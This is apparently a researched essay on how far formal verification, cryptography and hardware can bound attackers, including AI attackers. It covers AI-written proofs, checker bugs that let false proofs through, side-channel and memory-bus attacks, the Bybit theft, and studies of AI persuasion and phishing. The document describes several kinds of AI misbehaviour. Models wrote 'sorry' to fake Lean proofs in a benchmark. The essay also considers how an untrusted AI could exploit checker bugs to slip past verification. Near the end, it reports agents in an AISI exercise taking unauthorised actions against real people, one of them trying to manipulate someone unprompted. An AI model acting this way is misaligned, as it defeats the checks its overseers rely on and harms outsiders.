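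In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a verified compiler for C, and several other compilers by using a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs and looking for disagreements in the compiled results. They reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. Every other compiler had bugs in the middle stages of compilation, but they found none of these in CompCert after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted on seL4's website. They did find errors in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover.

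Attackers also tested verified software in HACMS, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA started in 2012. Before the engineers rebuilt the software, a team of professional hackers could take control of a small quadcopter. Afterwards the hackers had six weeks and the full source code but couldn't take control. In a later trial with Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter, the hackers already controlled the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could crash that part but couldn't reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the two apart.

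The engineers had verified only the small part of the helicopter that mattered most, the wall between compartments, and left the camera software as unreliable as ordinary software. The trial is good evidence that this design stops skilled people. Six weeks of human effort is much weaker evidence that it would stop a superintelligence, so confidence about that has to rest mostly on the proof and its assumptions.

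In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for weak points in the proofs of three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and have to stay consistent when machines crash or messages get lost. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One tool reported success when the solver it relied on had crashed. They found no bugs in the protocols for staying consistent, which the proofs covered and which programmers often get wrong.

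### AI systems that write the proofs

Few organisations could devote 25 person-years to a proof for one small kernel. Since 2025, AI systems have greatly reduced the work involved. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. A model usually got five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers also had to scan for cheating. In Lean, for example, a model can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean will accept the gap with a warning.

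*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes two more tests, VeruSAGE and VeriStruct, which use Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. *PROMISE* (2026) reports that models still did poorly on large systems such as seL4 and the verified file system FSCQ.

| Test | What the AI had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny | Code and proof, mostly for single functions | 82% |
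| Vericoding in Verus | The same | 44% |
| Vericoding in Lean | The same, sometimes for several functions that work together | 27% |
| VeruSAGE | 849 proofs from eight real Rust projects | Over 80% |
| VeriStruct | Specifications and proofs for 129 functions in eleven data-structure modules | 128 functions |
| seL4 and FSCQ | Proofs of intermediate results | Often under 30% |

The three vericoding percentages do not compare the languages fairly, because Dafny and Verus fill in many routine steps with an automatic solver and the Lean set includes about 4,000 tasks from a harder collection. The change over time is more informative. On the narrower task of adding proofs to existing Dafny code, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

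*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) dates the turning point to late 2025, when leading models became much better at formal proof. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex outperformed systems built specifically to prove programs correct in Coq, an older proof language. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports proofs for more than thirty published algorithms, including an intricate one by Hopcroft and Tarjan that tests how well connected a network is. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used AI to prove that cryptographic code already in production is correct.

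The largest project so far appeared in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how a team at Google DeepMind verified the cryptographic library of Signal, a messaging app. People and Gemini agents first wrote a formal model of an ARM processor and of how Linux runs a program. They then wrote specifications for the cryptography and over 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the mathematics. They used another 5.3 million lines to check the library's binary code instruction by instruction. The total is more than thirty times the length of the proof that the original seL4 team wrote by hand.

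No one will read all 6.5 million lines, so confidence in the result depends on the checker, the specifications and the processor model. The agents flagged one percent of the codebase for people to review, which could still be tens of thousands of lines.

The proof covers only the cryptographic library and a little supporting code, not the rest of the app. It shows that the code correctly implements its specification, but the encryption's security still depends on hardness assumptions. If someone found a fast way to solve the lattice problems behind ML-KEM, even a correct ML-KEM program would be insecure.

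AI systems also write unverified software quickly. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) points out that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler could compile Linux, but nobody was proving it correct. The share of software with proofs could fall even as proofs become far cheaper.

### Where the faults turn up

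The projects of 2026 have mostly repeated the pattern that Fonseca's team found. In one of them, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged, so the agents had to prove other properties too.

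kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation so that nothing would suggest the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to attack it. The agent ran the program on more than 105 million inputs over about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two faults elsewhere. The part that reads the headers of zip archives, which nobody had verified, believed whatever file size a header claimed and could run out of memory.

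The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. It added 24 bytes to each memory request, and for an enormous request the total passed the largest number the runtime could hold and wrapped round to a small one, so the program tried to put a huge amount of data into a tiny space.

Specifications can be wrong even when their writers have a published standard to copy. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, reports thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in the cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal.

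In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for the developers that they had always told users what they verified and what they assumed, and that they were revising their documentation to make this clearer. He also wrote that no one had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) answered by describing three errors in the specifications and proofs. One was in the specification of ML-KEM, which involves dividing and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides. The specification added 1,664, the right amount for a divisor of 3,329, in another formula where the divisor was a power of two. As a result, decompressing 0 could give 832 instead of 0.

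The program itself used the right formula, so a complete proof attempt would have exposed the error. But under the normal build settings, the verifier accepted that part without checking it. It also accepted, without checking, a false claim that certain numbers are never more than 1, when they can be as large as 4,095. The project's documentation nevertheless listed the module with the false claim as fully verified.

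Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's firm, sells cryptographic audits and was in an open quarrel with the developers, so its account of the developers' motives calls for caution. Its technical claims are easy to check because it gives file names and examples. The three errors did not make the running code wrong, but they left people with less assurance than they thought they had.

Faults in proof checkers provided the most direct test of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument. In July 2026, release notes from Lean (2026) described a bug in its checker that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It mattered little, because anyone who could use it already had easier ways to cheat.

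Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Lean's checker accepted it because the checker failed to examine one part of a certain kind of definition, which let a false step through. According to Lean's notice about the fault, someone could have used it to prove any statement.

The developers' postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says that Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Nanoda did examine the part that Lean's checker had missed, but an unrelated bug caused it to accept the false step. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The developers published a fix for Lean an hour after they received a report.

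In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof that Lean marked as correct. This time the fault was in a library function for cutting up text, not in the checker.

The claim that no intelligence can prove a falsehood is about logic, so none of this refutes it. But a checker is a program, and an untrusted AI could search for a proof that exploits its bugs. Adding checkers helps less against such an AI than against random errors, because the AI can privately test each attempt against all the checkers. Defenders can use much smaller checkers, such as Metamath's, and prove that the checkers themselves are correct. They can also use AI to find the bugs first, as people did in these cases. Lean's developers now invite anyone to submit an independent checker to a public site, where disagreements between checkers expose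 mistakes.

### Can anyone specify what safe means?

Checkers are small, so people may eventually get them right. Andrew Dickson thinks the specifications are a much deeper problem. Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers people most want to prevent arise in the physical and social world.

One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

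Proof is harder still in biology, where Tegmark and Omohundro hope for DNA-synthesis machines that provably make nothing dangerous. Dickson argues that proving a new sequence harmless would require predicting what it does in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation of one deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. The prediction would also need accurate starting data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes. Dickson adds that even with a perfect proof about a machine, buyers couldn't be sure that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof.

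A commenter on the post replied that Dickson had made the task harder than the original proposal did. A machine that provably refuses to make certain listed pathogens only has to compare orders with a list, not simulate a human body. This is a much more realistic target, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

In the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but wanted engineers to design systems so that they can be verified. That would avoid the need for a method that can check every possible program, which is impossible. He also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday matter. Another commenter replied that engineers rarely work from that theory. They use approximations fitted to experiments and build in large safety margins to cover the effects they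 can't model.

The disagreement is smaller for kernels and cryptographic code, because a processor's instructions have exact definitions and a cryptographic standard states which output each input should give. Dickson himself supports verifying such software. The results from seL4, CompCert and the zlib project suggest that such proofs do remove the errors they cover. The libcrux errors show that people can still write the specification incorrectly, but they can find such mistakes by comparing it with the standard, while no equivalent document exists for "do not harm people".

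One commenter pointed out that proving a program can't harm anything else requires a description of everything it might affect, whereas proving that no input can make it misbehave requires a description of the program itself. In the commenter's example, a program sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet and happens to trigger a bug that nobody knows about. The proof would have to include that database and its bug.

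Formal verification is therefore more useful for keeping an AI out of a system than for guaranteeing that a capable AI will be safe wherever it acts. Omohundro says he focuses on infrastructure. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety and that verified tools would be uncompetitive as replacements for generally capable AI.

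Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own hidden equipment outside any verified infrastructure. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the years before it exists will be the most dangerous.

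## How do attackers bypass sound cryptography through code and hardware?

A security proof for a cipher is about a mathematical function that turns a key and a message into a ciphertext. A computer calculating that function takes time, uses power and gives off faint radio waves. Its program may also contain a mistake and calculate a different function. An attacker who exploits any of these doesn't have to solve the hard problem the cipher depends on.

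Suppose a device opens for anyone who sends it a secret 16-byte code. There are 256¹⁶ = 2¹²⁸ possible codes, so trying them all is infeasible. But the program checks the guess byte by byte and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first byte is right. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 256 tries to find the first byte, another 256 to find the second, and so on. Because the attacker can find each byte separately, the whole code takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

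Random variation in the timings protects the device less than one might expect. If the variation is a thousand times larger than the difference the attacker is looking for, the attacker can average it out with about a million measurements of each guess, or around four billion (2³²) in total. To raise the work back to 2¹²⁸ measurements when the difference is a nanosecond, the device would need random delays that varied by about nine years.

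Constant-time code is a much better defence. It compares all sixteen bytes even after it finds a mismatch, and returns only the final result. If every instruction takes the same time for all data, the timing contains no information about the secret, and the attacker again needs 2¹²⁸ guesses. This protection holds only if the processor behaves as the programmer assumed.

Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computer takes to perform private-key operations could reveal the keys of RSA and other public-key schemes. In 2003, David Brumley and Dan Boneh recovered an RSA key from a web server in about two hours by timing its responses over a local network, without any advance in factoring.

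### Mistakes in cryptographic libraries

Most programmers use a shared library for encryption instead of writing their own, so one mistake in a library can affect many products. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) reported that the model had found weaknesses in several of the most popular libraries. Some would let an attacker decrypt private messages or forge certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity. Anthropic attributes all of these weaknesses to errors in the code, unlike the model's later results on HAWK and reduced AES, which were about the algorithms themselves.

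The best-documented case is wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (Solar Designer, 2026) lists 21 vulnerabilities that the April release fixed and credits eight of them to Anthropic or to researchers working with Claude.

One of the eight involved authentication tags. AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, attaches a 16-byte tag to each message, and a forger who guesses the tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. For one message format, wolfSSL didn't enforce a minimum tag length, so an attacker could shorten the tag to a single byte and have a 1 in 256 chance of guessing it, without breaking AES.

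The most severe flaw was in how wolfSSL checked digital signatures. A signature covers a short fingerprint of a document, and wolfSSL accepted fingerprints shorter than the standards allow. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview built a working attack that could forge certificates, so a criminal could have run a fake bank website that looked genuine. In another signature scheme, wolfSSL failed to check that two numbers were in the permitted range, so a forger could sign any message in anyone's name without knowing any secrets.

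Botan, another library, had a simpler flaw. It trusted any certificate whose identifying details matched those of a certificate on the trusted list, without checking that the two were the same. An attacker's certificate with copied details could therefore be accepted. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

Many of the other flaws were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for its data. Claude models found one in the libgcrypt library's code for ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard. Moving an application to stronger mathematics can make it less safe, because people have had less time to find bugs in the new code.

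wolfSSL says that it already spent thousands of dollars a month testing its two million lines of code with other AI models, and that none of them found what Mythos Preview did. Both companies gain from telling this story, but the flaws and their fixes are public. Carlini and colleagues don't give a price for the library flaws. A search of the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs, and turned up a 27-year-old bug and several dozen other findings.

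Repairs have been much slower than discovery. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the company sent many others straight to developers without outside review. After developers fix a vulnerability, they still have to get users to install the fix.

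No known law sets a minimum effort for exploiting a coding error. But the error need not exist, and correcting it removes that attack for every adversary. A formal proof can rule out whole classes of errors in the code it covers. Symbolic Software (2026), the firm in dispute with the developers of libcrux, reported five more bugs in the developers' products. One was that a program for secure web connections didn't validate certificates at all, so even with correct encryption it would connect to an impostor.

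Other defences make errors harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from measures that mainly make an attack tedious, and expect the tedious kind to weaken because a model can work through the steps quickly. In their Linux tests, barriers kept Mythos Preview from turning any of the remotely triggerable memory errors it found into a remote takeover, even after several thousand scans. But when it had an ordinary user's access to the machine, it combined two to four flaws to take full control in nearly a dozen cases.

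Linux loads its kernel at a random place in memory. They count this as a hard barrier, but some of the model's attacks used an extra flaw to locate the kernel. The randomization raised the number of flaws an attacker needs, but it didn't set a limit the way a 128-bit key does.

### Power, radio waves and noise

A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it processes. In 1999, Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that an attacker could recover the key inside a smart card by measuring the card's power use many times. AES first combines each byte of the key with one byte of the message, so an attacker can again test the sixteen bytes of a 128-bit key separately.

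Neural networks are good at finding such patterns. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, review work in which a network recovered an AES key from a single power measurement of a device protected against this kind of attack. They say that older statistical methods would need millions of measurements. In some studies, networks trained on one device also worked on others of the same type. Another group used consumer equipment to recover a key from radio emissions 25 metres away, though in a laboratory with less interference than an ordinary building.

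Physics does limit these leaks, because heat produces electrical noise in the chip and the receiver that restricts how much each measurement can reveal. If each encryption leaks at most a millionth of a bit about the key, a million encryptions leak at most one bit, whoever analyses them. A device that changed its key every million encryptions would leave the attacker with almost the whole search still to do, as long as the old keys gave no help with the new one. The size of the leak is uncertain, though, because engineers have to estimate it using the receivers and methods they know about, and the neural networks show that such estimates can be too low.

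Distance is a weaker protection than key length. Far from the device, the signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so moving from 25 metres to 25 kilometres makes the signal a million times weaker. The attacker then needs about a million times as many measurements, or a much better antenna. Adding 20 bits to a key makes brute force about a million times harder, with almost no extra computation for the user.

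Some noise is not fundamental, and a clever attacker can remove it. In 2009, Scott Crosby, Dan Wallach and Rudolf Riedi found that varying delays on the internet limited remote timing measurements to an accuracy of 15 to 100 microseconds. In 2020, Tom Van Goethem and colleagues detected timing differences of 100 nanoseconds by sending pairs of requests that travelled together, so the same delays affected both.

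Masking makes better use of noise. A masked chip splits each secret bit into random bits, called shares, that add up to the secret. With two shares, it represents a 1 as either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, chosen at random. Either share alone reveals nothing, so the attacker has to measure both. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, an attack that took about 100 measurements without masking takes roughly 10,000 with two shares, and each further share multiplies the number by another 100. With twenty shares, the attacker would need about 10⁴⁰ measurements, more than the number of 128-bit keys. The defender's computing grows only with the square of the number of shares, so twenty shares require about 400 times as much.

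Cryptographers have proved results of this kind since 1999. The proofs cover every possible method of analysis, but only if there is enough noise and each share leaks separately. On a real chip, signals in neighbouring wires can affect each other and leak a combination of shares. Designers also use weaker masking to save time and space. Mothukuri and Parizi report that neural networks defeated Rotating S-boxes Masking, which uses a small fixed set of masks instead of fresh random ones. Masking can restore a hard limit, but only on chips that meet the assumptions, which engineers have to check by measurement.

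### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, several research teams disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in processor design. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. Nearly all software relied on the assumption that discarded work has no effect that another program can detect.

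The assumption was false because discarded instructions can change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Cached data takes less time to read, so a program can work out from timings what the processor fetched while running those instructions. Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's private memory on most Intel processors then in use, at up to about 500 kilobytes per second. Spectre also affected processors from AMD and ARM, and could make a correct program reveal its secrets.

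Ordinary code review could not have found these flaws, because the programs had no errors. A proof such as seL4's would not have exposed them either, because its confidentiality theorem does not cover timing.

Operating systems blocked Meltdown by keeping the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs ran, which slowed some tasks considerably. Intel later changed its chips. Spectre has been harder to fix because it comes from guessing itself, which does much to make processors fast. In 2019, researchers at Google concluded that software alone could not keep secrets from untrusted code running in the same process. Web browsers now put different sites in separate processes, which uses more memory. They also made their clocks less precise, which only slows an attacker down.

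A cache leak doesn't weaken with the attacker's distance from the building, as a radio signal does, because the attacker's program runs on the same machine. The program can repeat its measurements millions of times, and no known physical law makes such leaks hard to exploit. But a processor that doesn't guess which instructions to run next doesn't have this leak. The makers of the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, said in 2018 that all their models were safe from Spectre and Meltdown for this reason.

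Simple hardware is also easier to verify. In 2022, Anish Athalye, Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich at MIT proved that several small security devices reveal nothing through their wires beyond what their specifications allow. The proofs cover the software and the processor together, cycle by cycle, so they rule out timing leaks as well as coding errors. For attacks through the wires, this comes close to restoring the hard limit set by the cryptography. The proofs don't cover power use or radio emissions, and nobody has done the same for a fast modern processor.

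Constant-time code can also leak secrets if its design ignores a physical effect. In 2022, another research team showed with an attack called Hertzbleed that many processors change their clock speed according to how much power they use, which depends on the data. The same instructions could therefore take different amounts of time for different secrets. The team used this to recover keys remotely from constant-time code for SIKE, shortly before mathematicians broke SIKE itself.

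### Reading protected memory

Customers who rent a cloud server may not want its owner to see their data. Intel and AMD sell processors with protected areas, called trusted execution environments, which encrypt data before sending it to the memory chips. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that it is running particular code inside a protected area.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that place a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot.

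| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Worked out protected data from repeated ciphertexts |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted keys and forged attestations |

Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM. SecurityWeek reports that an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, BadRAM, used equipment costing $10. The chipmakers fixed that problem in software, but Battering RAM worked despite the fixes. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the Battering RAM and WireTap boards at $50 to $1,000.

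Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe building their attack equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They note that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

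These attacks didn't require breaking AES, because in the affected processors the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values. According to Intel, the WireTap team used this to build a dictionary from ciphertexts to the original data. Constant-time code didn't help, because the information came from what the processor read and wrote, not how long it took.

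Intel's older protection for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it covered only 512 megabytes. The server version covers up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up some guarantees to reach that size.

With a stolen key, the researchers could sign false statements that an unprotected program was running in a protected area. They also obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that is advertised as offering private contracts and had a market value of $57 million.

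Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its product isn't meant to stop such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that AMD plans no fix. That position is reasonable for a server in a guarded data centre, but some customers, particularly blockchain networks, bought the technology so that they wouldn't have to trust whoever held the machine.

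Encryption that never produces the same output twice, combined with checks for altered or replayed data, would again force an attacker on the memory connection to break the cipher. Intel told the researchers that it could not update existing chips to do this. Some blockchain networks are now adopting checks that a server is in a secure location, which make the attack harder because the attacker has to get past the guards or fool the check.

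A key in use exists as a pattern of electric charges in the chip, and no known law of physics prevents an attacker who has the processor and good enough instruments from reading it. The defender's best hope is to detect the intrusion and erase the key before the attacker can read it.

Keeping the machine away from the attacker works better, and physical limits can slow the theft of data. In 2015, researchers at Ben-Gurion University put their own software on two unconnected computers and used heat to send data between them, over distances of up to 40 centimetres and at no more than eight bits an hour. At that speed, stealing a gigabyte would take over 100,000 years, but a 256-bit key would take only 32 hours.

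### Tampering before delivery

Attackers can tamper with a machine before it is sold, so a buyer who guards it perfectly may still be exposed. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, for decades, The Washington Post reported in 2020. The agencies had some of the machines rigged so they could read customers' messages.

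Tampering can be much harder to see in a modern chip. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described a way to sabotage a random number generator based on Intel's by changing only the electrical properties of some transistors. The keys it produced still looked like random 128-bit numbers and passed the standard tests, but as few as 2³² were possible. An attacker who knew about the change could try them all in minutes, while anyone else would still have to search 2¹²⁸.

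Verifying a chip's design doesn't help if the factory builds something else, so someone has to inspect the finished chip. A year after Becker's paper, another team showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes. In 2023, researchers in Germany and Belgium compared images of four chips with design files that they had altered in 40 places. They found 37 of the differences and missed three, all on the chip with the smallest features.

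Preparing a chip for this kind of inspection normally destroys it, so buyers can check only a sample. If one chip in a thousand is bad, inspecting 100 gives only about a 10% chance of finding one, even if the microscope reveals every bad chip in the sample. An attacker who wants to reach one particular customer may need to tamper with just one chip.

Buyers can avoid depending on a single factory for random numbers. If a device combines random bits from two independently made chips, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one chip produces truly random bits and neither has access to the other's output before producing its own. This protection holds however skilled the saboteur is. It requires a combining circuit that has not been sabotaged, but that circuit can be simple enough to build from parts that people can inspect.

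## How do attackers bypass secure systems through people?

An attacker who can't find a flaw in a cipher, its code or its hardware can target someone who is authorized to use the key. Any useful system has such people, since data that nobody could decrypt would be worthless to its owner. If one of them approves a payment because of a lie, a bribe or a threat, the resulting signature is as valid as any other.

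Forging a Bitcoin or Ethereum signature takes about 2¹²⁸ steps by the best known method for ordinary computers. Nobody can give a comparable figure for how much effort it takes to get the key's owner to sign. Cryptographers have no hardness assumption about people, and a more capable attacker may need much less effort.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed the North Korean state.

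The wallet that held the money was a small program on the Ethereum blockchain. It acted on an instruction only after at least three authorised people had signed it, each with a separate key. The signers all proposed and reviewed instructions on a web page run by another company, Safe.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed the theft in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The thieves first took over a Safe developer's computer. Communications of the ACM cites a report that they did this by social engineering, which means deceiving people to gain access. They then altered the web page. It still worked normally for Safe's other customers, but when a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the page sent a different instruction to the signer's device. The page then attached the resulting signature to the original transfer, so the next signer would see nothing odd.

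The signers believed they were moving ether, Ethereum's currency, between two of Bybit's own accounts. But the instruction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the thieves had written. The thieves could then take everything, including 401,347 ether.

All the signatures were genuine, and the blockchain checked them correctly. The signers' devices received the real instruction, but few people could have understood what the devices displayed. Some device models can show an instruction's technical fields, while others ask the owner to sign without seeing them. In those fields, the main warning signs were an unfamiliar address and a 1 in place of a 0. Five weeks earlier, Bybit had signed a legitimate instruction that also contained the 1.

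Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved the transfer that night and learned of the theft half an hour later, according to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). He later said that such a transfer "shows a lot of code" instead of a clear destination and that he hadn't checked this one fully, American Banker reports. Xataka On's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery* adds that his team had noticed problems between Safe and Bybit's security systems three or four months earlier but had kept using Safe.

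### Bribes and threats

Some people help an attacker knowingly. In 2025, criminals bribed overseas customer-support agents of Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' records. Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025) says the agents exposed no passwords, keys or funds. The records covered less than 1% of the exchange's monthly users, or fewer than 80,000 people according to Fortune (2025). On 11 May, the criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

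A later article in Fortune (2025) explains that bribing a few people gave criminals records that helped them pose as Coinbase staff and deceive many others, though the records couldn't open the company's vaults. Some customers sent the criminals money, and Coinbase promised to reimburse them.

Encryption could not have prevented this, because the agents had permission to read the records. Monitoring worked only partly. According to Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025), Coinbase had already caught and dismissed agents for collecting information they didn't need, but it didn't realise they had all been part of one campaign until after the ransom demand.

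Threats can work on people who would refuse a bribe. In January 2025, kidnappers in France abducted David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. They cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom.

### How persuasive is AI?

Persuasion requires only a conversation, whereas bribery and kidnapping require someone to take risks in the physical world. AI systems are now better than skilled people at some kinds of persuasion.

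The best evidence comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In their main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

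The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group were professional fundraisers from a single firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
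|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No individual, coached or not, had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

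The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

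In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who had talked to one of 18 professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

These results come from strangers exchanging typed messages in a paid survey. The software stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which may have slowed them down. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. That decline matters to a political campaign, but an attacker may need someone to stay persuaded for only a minute.

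### Phishing

A phishing email tries to get its reader to click a link or hand over a password. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 7,741 addresses at a university, as part of the university's security training. For the personalised AI emails, a program searched the web for each address, summarised what it found and wrote a message for that person. The links led to a page that explained the exercise.

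| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Here the human did better than the AI. One experienced security researcher wrote all the personalised human emails, spending about seven minutes on each. The AI emails cost about three cents each, and the team used only small models that ran on its own hardware. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the team's research institute, argues that stronger models and people without security training would probably produce more clicks. But the university had told its spam filter to let every email through, which a real attacker couldn't arrange.

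People with the most public information about them were about half as likely to click as the rest. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles, which made the messages vaguer, so collecting more data did not help.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which AI and human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% in a control group. The experiment had only 101 participants across four groups, so the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points.

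Even a 10% success rate is enough for an attacker who needs to fool only one person in an organisation. If 50 people each have an independent 10% chance of clicking a link in an email, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. Sending those 50 emails would cost about $1.50. A click alone doesn't let the attacker in, but it gives them a chance to steal a password or install software.

### An agent that invented supporters

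In these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate someone without being told to. AISI had set agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber safeguards were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

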